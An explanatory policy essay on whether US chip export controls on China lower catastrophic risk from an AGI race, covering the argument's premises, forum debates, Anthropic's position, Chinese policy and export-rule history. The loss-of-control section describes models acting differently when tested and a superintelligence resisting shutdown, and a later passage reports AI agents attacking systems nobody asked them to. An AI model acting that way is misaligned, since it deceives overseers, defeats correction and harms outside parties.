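# Whether slowing China's development of artificial general intelligence reduces catastrophic risk from an AGI race

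## The argument and its premises

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with the software and machines for making them. The official reasons concern national security, but some people support the restrictions because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and think a race between the two countries makes one more likely. They argue that if China falls further behind, American developers will feel less pressure to rush and will have time to make their systems safe.

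Others also fear a catastrophe from AGI but doubt that slowing China would make one less likely. Within a week of the announcement, poppinfresh (2022) asked in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* how the new rules would change the odds of a global catastrophe. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss such risks. A commenter, aogara, expected the rules to set Chinese AI back by a few years and considered that good, but also expected a higher chance of war and less American influence over Chinese AI later on. Geoffrey Miller thought the rules would signal to Beijing that it was in an arms race and so push it to invest more. Thomas Kwa replied to a sceptic that several effects mattered and that they worked in opposite directions. Most people in this exchange took the danger of AI for granted and disagreed over the largely factual questions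 of how much chips matter, what a leader does with a lead, and how Beijing would react.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it slightly differently, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. They expect that superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, may soon follow. Compute is the processing power, from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or related services to another country. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a civilisational scale, such as loss of control over AI or a great-power war.

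An AGI race is a contest in which developers or states hurry to build AGI first because each fears another will. Such a race may have no finish line. *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that getting a powerful system first is not enough for a good outcome. A race can also happen without both sides wanting one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but think it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that a race is on.

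A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capabilities. In December 2026, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated the American lead at six to seven months. It estimated that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American ones and learn from their work. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, so an advantage of that size currently goes with a lead of roughly half a year.

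### How a race could lead to catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues start from the claim that developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they ignore safety. The worst outcome they consider is that people lose control of AI altogether. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. They can see what a system does but mostly not why, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would also have an incentive to resist shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

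Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether such a system will arise. But looking for the problem takes time, so a developer who believes a rival is close behind has a reason to look less hard, and so does the rival. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival.

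An AGI race could also lead to war. AI capability is harder to measure than stocks of missiles and planes, so two states could enter a confrontation each believing it would win. A state might also strike first if it saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons are a strong deterrent, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over research that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two powers could end up fighting over anyway.

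In Perry World House's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage names misuse, as well as accidents and violent conflict, as a result of cutting corners. Sarah Kreps disagrees, arguing in the same collection that the dangers come largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge one another. Faster development, she argues, could therefore be stabilising. If she is right, haste is a smaller part of the problem than supporters of the restrictions assume.

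### Why chips are the lever

AI development depends on talent, data, energy, ideas and chips. China has plenty of talent, data and energy, and ideas are hard to contain. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and making the most advanced ones requires a few companies, many of them American, that nobody else can replace. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told the US Senate that access to chips and to the tools for making them is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)).

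The October 2022 rules restrict exports at four chokepoints in this chain. Each restriction closes a way around another, as Gregory Allen explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The most visible restriction is on the top chips. A seller needs a licence to send China any chip that performs at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials refuse these licences by default. The condition on data exchange limits the restriction to chips for data centres, where many chips work together on one model, and excludes fast chips for games consoles. The rules also apply to foreign companies that make chips with American technology.

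If Washington had only restricted chip sales, Chinese chip designers would have gained a captive market. By one estimate that Allen cites, Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. That revenue would have gone to domestic rivals, who could have used it to catch up. So the government also restricted the software that engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. The three leading suppliers of that software are all based in the United States. A Chinese designer with a pirated copy would still need a factory to make the chips, and the rules bar factories anywhere in the world from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. Factories that break this rule risk losing access to American equipment.

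That leaves Chinese factories, and the third chokepoint is the equipment they would need. For processors, the threshold is roughly the 16-nanometre generation, which Intel had more or less reached in 2014 and China's most advanced chipmaker only in 2022. The machines also need constant maintenance, which American engineers are no longer allowed to provide in China. China's last option would be to build its own equipment, but the American government restricted the components. Allen considers this the most durable American advantage of the four, because China would have to repeat seven decades of accumulated work.

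The Biden administration intended to hold the chip thresholds fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so the gap would grow by itself. But the government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026) and has since loosened some of them.

### The premises

The AGI rationale is the claim that the United States should restrict China's compute because doing so lowers the risk from an AGI race. It rests on five premises:

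1. Without the restriction, China would be a close competitor.
2. Restricting compute slows Chinese AI progress.
3. A larger lead lowers the pressure on the leader to cut corners.
4. The leader uses the slack for safety.
5. The side effects do not cancel the gain.

If any of the first four premises is false, slowing China does not bring the claimed benefit. For example, restrictions achieve little if China would have trailed by several years anyway. Chhabra thinks it would not have, and said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that if China had the chips as well as the talent and the energy, there would be "a much tighter race today". Both his claim and any estimate of how much the restrictions have slowed China depend on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe.

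Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. A developer under less pressure could be careful, but whether it is depends on what else it wants. It might instead pursue profit or try to beat another American company, which a lead over China does not slow down.

Premise 5 is a comparison, and it could fail even if the other four hold. Possible harms include a greater chance of war, distrust that makes any agreement on AI harder to reach, and the loss of leverage once China makes its own chips. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a commenter on aogara's post about the rules argued that an embargo can be used only once and loses its effect over time. The commenter also worried that China would have less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if it could no longer buy their best chips.

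### How supporters have put it

The post *US restricts GPU sales to China* appeared in October 2022. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI.) In the comments, one participant divided the case for the restrictions into three claims. The first was that alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, is more likely to succeed if American groups build AGI, because some influential people in the United States take the problem seriously and almost nobody in China does. The second was that slowing Chinese progress is good, either because it makes the United States more likely to build AGI first or because it gives alignment work more time to happen and to spread to China. The third was that American export bans on compute can slow Chinese AI.

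The participant believed all three, with reservations. A Chinese language model, CodeGeeX, had just finished training on Huawei's chips, which counted against the claim that export bans would work, though a slowdown of a few years still seemed plausible. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a Taiwanese company had manufactured those chips and could no longer do so. The participant later took back the remark that nobody in China took alignment seriously, after learning of groups there that did, and added that American policy looked harmful to the extent that bad relations kept alignment work from spreading. The participant thought the strongest argument against restrictions was that a slowdown of this kind works only once, and the moment when it matters most may come later.

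These claims involve two different mechanisms, one in which the safer party wins and another in which everyone gets more time. The five premises argue only for the second, and the three claims leave out what looks like the weakest part of that argument, which is that somebody would use the extra time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed that the American government would care about alignment, and that China would neither start a preventive war nor refuse the safety regime Washington offered it.

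The best-known version of the argument includes a numerical example. It comes from *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider 2025), a ChinaTalk interview from 5 February 2025, which asked Anthropic's chief executive how someone who had worried about racing came to favour export controls. Amodei replied that if two countries were level at every stage, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and anyone who proposed a safety law in the United States would be told that China would jump ahead. He thought that objection was correct, so he proposed creating a margin. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making sure its systems were safe and still be in front.

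He argued that a country can gain such a margin either by speeding up, which uses up the time it needs for care, or by holding its adversary back, which does not. He expected the decisive period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, so he was not very worried that China would probably make competitive chips in ten or fifteen years. He was also less worried about rivalry among American companies than about rivalry with China, because one law can bind all the companies but no law binds both Washington and Beijing. He said that the plan might be futile.

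The calculation depends heavily on the size of the lead. Using six months of a 24-month lead leaves eighteen, but using six months of the six- or seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimated for December 2026 leaves almost nothing if Chinese laboratories keep up their speed in the meantime. The ChinaTalk article argues that they would slow down, since they would have less new American work to learn from. Amodei's argument therefore requires a lead much longer than the present one.

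Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act now. According to the paper, Chinese laboratories have stayed close by getting American chips through smuggling and data centres abroad, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The paper asks policymakers to close both routes and describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the controls hold, and Chinese models don't reach the abilities of 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are level or a few months behind.

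The safety argument is secondary in the paper. Anthropic writes that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. But it mainly describes the lead as a way to give democracies room to set the rules and norms for AI. Amodei's earlier idea of setting aside a quarter of the lead for safety was more specific and easier to check.

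Anthropic sells AI models and has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese developers, one of which, DeepSeek, Amodei called a new competitor in the 2025 interview. Chip controls deprive such competitors of their main input, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's products from imitation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* includes export controls among the policies, such as military partnerships and lighter regulation, that technology companies have promoted with talk of a race against China. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its estimates against other people's, but only a weak reason to reject the reasoning. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has a commercial interest in opposing the controls, and argues that every sale it loses in China creates a customer for Huawei.

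### Two neighbouring arguments

Much of the case in Anthropic's paper is about who wins. AI could let the Chinese Communist Party carry out surveillance and repression without relying on human enforcers, who have until now limited what authoritarian governments can do, and it could shift the military balance. Anyone convinced by this has a reason to restrict chips even if American developers would waste their entire lead. Someone could also think the two governments about equally dangerous and still accept the five premises. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken by a rival among the three dangers of a race, alongside war and loss of control, but also note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Statements in favour of export controls often mix the argument about who wins with the argument from the five premises, although evidence for one does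 little to support the other.

The other related view is that AI development should slow down everywhere. Amodei (2026) called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that followed a summer in which AI had sped up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. A chip embargo on China does not provide that extra time, because it delays the follower while the leader may still reach AGI on the same date.

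Amodei's essay proposing an AI slowdown also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The two proposals are connected because a country can slow down only as far as its lead allows, a limit that Amodei accepts for democracies competing with China, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. A few months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had described export controls more modestly, as one of several measures that safety advocates supported to keep options open while the risks were still unclear. Such options help only if someone uses them, and a government can cut off Chinese laboratories without slowing American ones.

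## Setting the baseline: what would happen without restrictions

The effect of a restriction is measured against a baseline, which is what would happen without it, so the same delay can have different effects depending on the baseline. Suppose an embargo delays Chinese AI by a year. If China would otherwise have trailed by three months, the American lead grows to fifteen months, which might well change how American developers behave. If China would otherwise have trailed by five years, the lead grows to six, but American developers already had little reason to hurry because of China.

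The baseline also depends on which decision is being judged. For the rules of October 2022, it is an imagined four years in which Nvidia sold China whatever China wanted to buy. For a rule proposed in December 2026, it is a world where the existing rules stay in place, and the comparison shows what the new rule would add. So good evidence that the old rules slowed China is only weak evidence for adding new ones.

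Even without American restrictions, trade in chips would not be free. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable chip but well below the company's best. Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If Washington dropped its rules, Chinese laboratories would probably still get fewer chips than they wanted. It is hard to say whether Beijing would have been so protective if Washington had never restricted chip sales, since technological self-reliance was a Chinese goal long before 2022.

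### What China is aiming for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. A freelance journalist later found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it, and none offering evidence that China was racing. The report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. The journalist compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of Soviet superiority in nuclear missiles, although the Soviet Union turned out to have only four intercontinental missiles to the United States' dozens.

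The critique had its own weaknesses. It relied partly on China's 2017 national AI plan, which set a target of a one-trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030. That is a large industry, but far smaller than one would expect if machines could do nearly any job. A commenter pointed out that almost everyone had changed their mind about AI since 2017, so a government that was now racing would probably have decided to do so recently. The commenter also thought the technical slips were irrelevant to whether AGI was close. The journalist replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself informative. It is slightly informative, although the commission would also have found no evidence if the programme were secret.

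Official documents since then are a better guide. The main one is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, in which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), asked every part of the economy to adopt AI. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the targets are adoption of new AI applications above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The Chinese academic Gong Ke said at Davos that the document does not mention AGI or chips. He thought the government understood the importance of both but put more weight on spreading AI through the economy (Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*). The emphasis had not changed by December 2026, when a planning official named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for the next stage (Xinhua, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026).

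The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's national priorities for 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The plan came out in March 2026 and refers to AI 52 times, against six in the previous plan. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes the AGI passage as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and reads "exploring" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that today's methods are the only route. The passage takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, as *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan points out that the government's work report for the year leaves AGI out, and concludes that officials consider it worth pursuing over several years but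 not urgent. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

The plan's Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous, since it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) warns that it need not carry the associations of "AGI" in English. It might refer to a system that can be used in different settings, such as hospitals and steelworks.

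The ambiguity matters most for the best-documented opposing view. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Beijing treats research on general intelligence and adoption of AI across the economy as mutually supporting parts of one strategy. According to the paper, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to push into the unexplored frontiers of AI and in April 2025 to seize the advantage. The city of Beijing and two national ministries have backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and several provinces have run programmes under the same name.

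Some of this evidence is strong. The Beijing institute's stated task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human being, which describes AGI however the term is translated. Other evidence is weaker. Anhui province's competition for "general AI" drew more than 300 project teams and rewarded applications, which sounds more like general-purpose software. The Jamestown article also counts the AI+ Initiative's support for AI agents as support for AGI, but this is an inference because the document does not use the term. Still, the article is right that a government can want both things. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reported that guidelines from October 2026 called for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power while warning officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new technology.

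Opinion about whether China is pursuing AGI has shifted. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and considered current methods a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. In 2026, after the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai had released models close to the best in the world, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception that China was not serious about AGI. But good models are stronger evidence of what a laboratory can do than of what its government wants. A more direct sign came after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find software security flaws, in the spring of 2026. Some Chinese officials compared it to a nuclear weapon for the AI era, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*. Beijing has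 also been supporting domestic developers through a national fund.

#### What the laboratories want

The heads of some Chinese companies speak about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, repeatedly told investors in the spring of 2026 that he remained committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

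Leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors describe the sequence he expects, according to a Chinese news site's digest, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Models that reason step by step lead to agents, then to models that keep learning after training and could develop their own successors, with robots coming last. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that nearly all of DeepSeek's resources go into this work, but also that its researchers rarely work overtime and that Liang does not sound like he is in a hurry. The dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. An AGI race requires haste and the fear of a rival, so Liang seems to be pursuing AGI without quite racing for it. But he was also asking for money, and a company that is behind has a strong incentive to tell investors that the contest is far from over.

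Much of the argument that China isn't racing rests on an odd comparison between Chinese government plans and statements by the heads of American companies. The two governments look more alike when compared with each other. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in the DigiChina collection that both governments' plans treat AI as central to strategic competition and call for faster development and wider use. Both countries also have companies that say they want AGI, though the American ones have far more chips.

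The shortage of chips makes all this evidence about intentions harder to interpret. According to *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers have concentrated on efficiency and adoption partly because export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for them to compete on compute. Their behaviour under the restrictions is therefore a poor guide to what they would do without them, and some of the restraint that critics of the controls cite may be a result of the controls.

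Chinese laboratories are short of talent as well as chips. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. More compute would make Chinese laboratories more attractive to such researchers but would not close the pay gap. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions, especially those in central policy documents, for achievements.

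#### The fast follower

A third possibility, between racing and indifference, is that China is a fast follower, which waits for others to show that something works and then reproduces it quickly and cheaply. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant drew on this view to argue that China had neither the will nor the motive to race to AGI unless American companies talked it into racing. The participant concluded that it would be good if American blunders let chips go to China, where people would use them for something else, which is the opposite of what the AGI rationale for restrictions implies.

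Another participant objected that Liang had founded DeepSeek to overcome China's reluctance to innovate, and cited its V3 model. Many large models consist of small networks called experts and use only a few of them on any one piece of text. V3 used eight at a time, when one or two had been usual. The first participant called this optimisation and reserved the word innovation for ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Whoever is right about V3, Liang's later statements to investors suggest that at least someone in China has the motive.

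A follower slows down when the leader does, so American developers can be more cautious than the size of their lead suggests. Restricting the follower's chips therefore adds less safety. A follower can still put pressure on the leader, because it takes customers and may reproduce a dangerous capability within months of its first appearance.

On this evidence, the most likely baseline is a government that puts adoption first and a few companies that want AGI and would use more chips to pursue it. This only partly supports the first premise of the AGI rationale, that China would be a close competitor. It does not support the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, though that claim could become more accurate. A participant in the 2023 forum debates, who had lived in China for almost a decade, argued that Beijing had given up nothing by holding back because it was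 too far behind to have a choice. The gap is now roughly half a year, so Beijing gives up more by holding back.

### When AGI arrives

A restriction takes time to work and may later wear off, so its value depends on when AGI arrives. In 2025 David Manheim argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that policies about where chips are made and used would matter little whenever that happened. He reasoned that if AI took off before about 2028, new factories and power plants could not be built in time to change where the chips were. If AI developed gradually and added a few percent a year to economic growth, the gains would go to whoever used it most, wherever the chips were. Chips would move to places with cheap power and willing buyers, as sanctioned oil does, and controls would raise the cost of that trade without stopping it.

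He also argued that cheap electricity could make up for poor chips. A chip that was a quarter as efficient would still be worth running if power cost less than a quarter as much. That calculation leaves out the cost of the chips, and cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of them. Qian makes the same point about China in 2026.

A commenter who worked on chip policy replied that Manheim had overlooked the decade before 2035. China could probably catch up substantially in chip-making after that but was much less likely to do so sooner, the commenter argued, and controls mattered a great deal in the meantime. The commenter added that controls didn't need to stop every chip to be useful. If the United States had ten times China's compute, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good. The commenter compared the controls to sanctions on Russian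 oil, which had leaked but still forced Russia to sell at 15 to 20 dollars a barrel below the world price.

Another commenter estimated that restrictions on chip sales start to affect new models after one to two years, because a buyer needs six to twelve months to obtain and install chips and another six to eighteen to develop a model on them. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect. China lost access in 2019 to the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the effect on its chip production was clear by 2023, so the commenter expected equipment controls imposed in 2025 to affect Chinese AI from around 2030.

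The commenter also expected the effect to last, perhaps into the 2040s. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, founded 23 years earlier to make chip-printing machines in China, still had almost no share of the market. It had not finished a machine of the older type that Chinese factories import, let alone one that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Manheim had thought that Chinese investment would overwhelm Western production after 2035. The commenter answered with a forecast that in 2025 China would spend $38 billion on chip-making equipment, while the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would spend a total of about $70 billion.

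Manheim changed his mind about much of this. He accepted that chips are harder to trade and rent than he had assumed, and added a note to his post saying that export controls would probably matter, even if policies to build chip factories at home would not. He kept his point about short timelines, since equipment controls that start to work in 2030 would come too late if the decisive events happen in 2029. He thought that in the fastest scenarios, safety would depend on international cooperation, and fights over hardware would do more harm than good.

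By the commenter's estimates, a new restriction on chip sales imposed in December 2026 would start to affect Chinese models between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and a new restriction on equipment would do so early in the 2030s. If AGI is a year away, both would take effect too late. The restrictions already in force would still matter, since they have kept China's stock of chips small for years. A ban on renting chips abroad would work faster than either new restriction, because it takes away compute that laboratories are already using. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals in November 2026, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Even if the decisive period comes in 2030, Amodei's latest date for it, new controls on chips would have time to take effect, but new controls on equipment would have hardly any.

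#### If superintelligence is not imminent

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs that chip policy depends largely on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable, if rivals could not quickly imitate it, and if China is racing at full speed.

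Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that blocking China's access to the best chips might have made sense if superintelligence had been a few years away and required those chips, because even a short delay would then have let American companies get there first. But by February 2026, the article argued, AI progress had stalled. Extra scale was producing only modest improvements, and language models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and ease of use. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. The article concluded that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place, for little benefit.

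The premise of a plateau proved wrong within the year. Within months Anthropic had introduced Mythos, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* calls the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. By September AI was speeding up its own development enough that Amodei was asking for a slowdown. The Brookings article had mistakenly cited better coding tools as evidence that future progress would come from useful applications rather than from a path to superintelligence. AI researchers spend much of their time writing software, so better coding tools also speed up work on the next model.

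The conditional part of the argument still stands. If superintelligence were decades away, there would be little race pressure to relieve, and the United States would be giving up sales and using up its leverage early. A reader who accepts this but rejects the prediction that AI progress will plateau has a good reason to keep the existing controls and not sell China more chips now. It is less clear that the same reader should want new controls, because the faster AI improves, the more likely it is that slow measures will come too late. Fast progress is therefore a poor argument for an equipment ban that takes five years to work.

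### Whom American developers are racing

Even if China wants AGI and controls can still slow it down, it may not be the rival that American developers are worried about. This point came up in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post announcing that AGI was in sight. When someone offered the chip rules as an example of regulation that could help, someone replied that they slow one country's AI without affecting the overall frontier of AGI development.

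A commenter thought this reasoning was too hasty, and the objection is a short version of the AGI rationale for restrictions. The post had reported that developers justify moving fast by saying it is better for them to reach AGI first than for a less careful organisation to do so. If restrictions hold back competitors in China, that excuse weakens, and frontier developers might slow down even though nobody has restricted them.

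The commenter then suggested two views that might lead someone to expect no effect. One was that developers see themselves as competing mainly with other American companies, and that AGI is too close for China to catch up. The other was that compute matters less than people suppose, perhaps because the leading companies already have all they need, in which case chip restrictions would do little in any country. The commenter also wondered whether an embargo on China might make politicians more willing to restrict chips at home, which would directly slow frontier AI development.

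If the main rivalry is among American companies, a delay in China leaves each of them with the same competitors. Policymakers in Washington could still cite competition from China as a reason not to regulate all of these companies at once. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". A longer lead might weaken that argument and make a safety law easier to pass. Amodei's case for export controls relies on similar reasoning.

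Slowing China would do more to bring about a domestic law if people could say how long a lead they wanted. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer about how far ahead would be enough. Qian thinks the anxiety comes from China's electricity, data and talent as well as the quality of its models, and a chip embargo does nothing about the first three. If no lead is ever long enough, slowing China will not bring a domestic law any closer.

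The baselines below can hold in combination. China might be a fast follower, for instance, while American companies mainly race one another.

| Baseline without the restriction | What slowing China would do |
|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories want AGI and would be close behind | Could ease the pressure on American developers |
| China follows fast | Less, because a follower already slows down when the leader does |
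| China puts adoption first and does not race | Little for safety, and it might provoke a race |
| AGI arrives by about the end of 2027 | Existing controls matter; new limits on chip sales come too late |
| AGI arrives between 2028 and the mid-2030s | The most, first through chips and later through equipment |
| AGI arrives after the mid-2030s | Depends on whether China can make advanced chips by then |
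| American companies mainly race one another | Little, unless it makes regulation at home easier |

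## Estimating how much restricted compute slows Chinese AI

The second premise of the AGI rationale, that restricting compute slows Chinese AI, is probably true. But the delay looks smaller than the usual estimates of the American lead, because much of that lead has other causes. Chinese laboratories have also never faced one stable embargo.

### How the rules changed

The US export rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slightly modified its chips to get under the limit and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim attributed this to errors in the rules' specification and wrote that these chips had enabled DeepSeek's rise.

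The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the department replaced the data-exchange test with one of performance density, roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch chips bound for China, and restricted more chip-making equipment. Those limits still apply, with an exception for the H200.

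In December 2024 the US government restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy. The industry had leaked the plan in July, and Heim describes how Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in the months between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks. The memory controls are still in force.

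The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 went much further. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with an exemption for 18 allies and a cap on exports to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026.

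The December 2025 decision to license H200 sales to China still stands but has changed little so far. Since January 2026, Washington has considered applications for the H200 and comparable chips if the seller shows that American buyers will still have enough supply and the Chinese customer submits the chips for testing in the United States (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as highly uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia has told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

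The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether that included a Malaysian data centre renting computing time to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than a small cluster of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Commerce Department is accepting comments until 19 January, so the rule may still change (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

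The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the largest customer of the company that runs the two biggest sites in Johor, Malaysia. The rule also does not yet stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes both gaps and expresses doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. There may also be a legal problem. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that.

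### How much compute China has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The unit leaves out software, which is less mature on Chinese chips, so it probably overstates their performance in practice.

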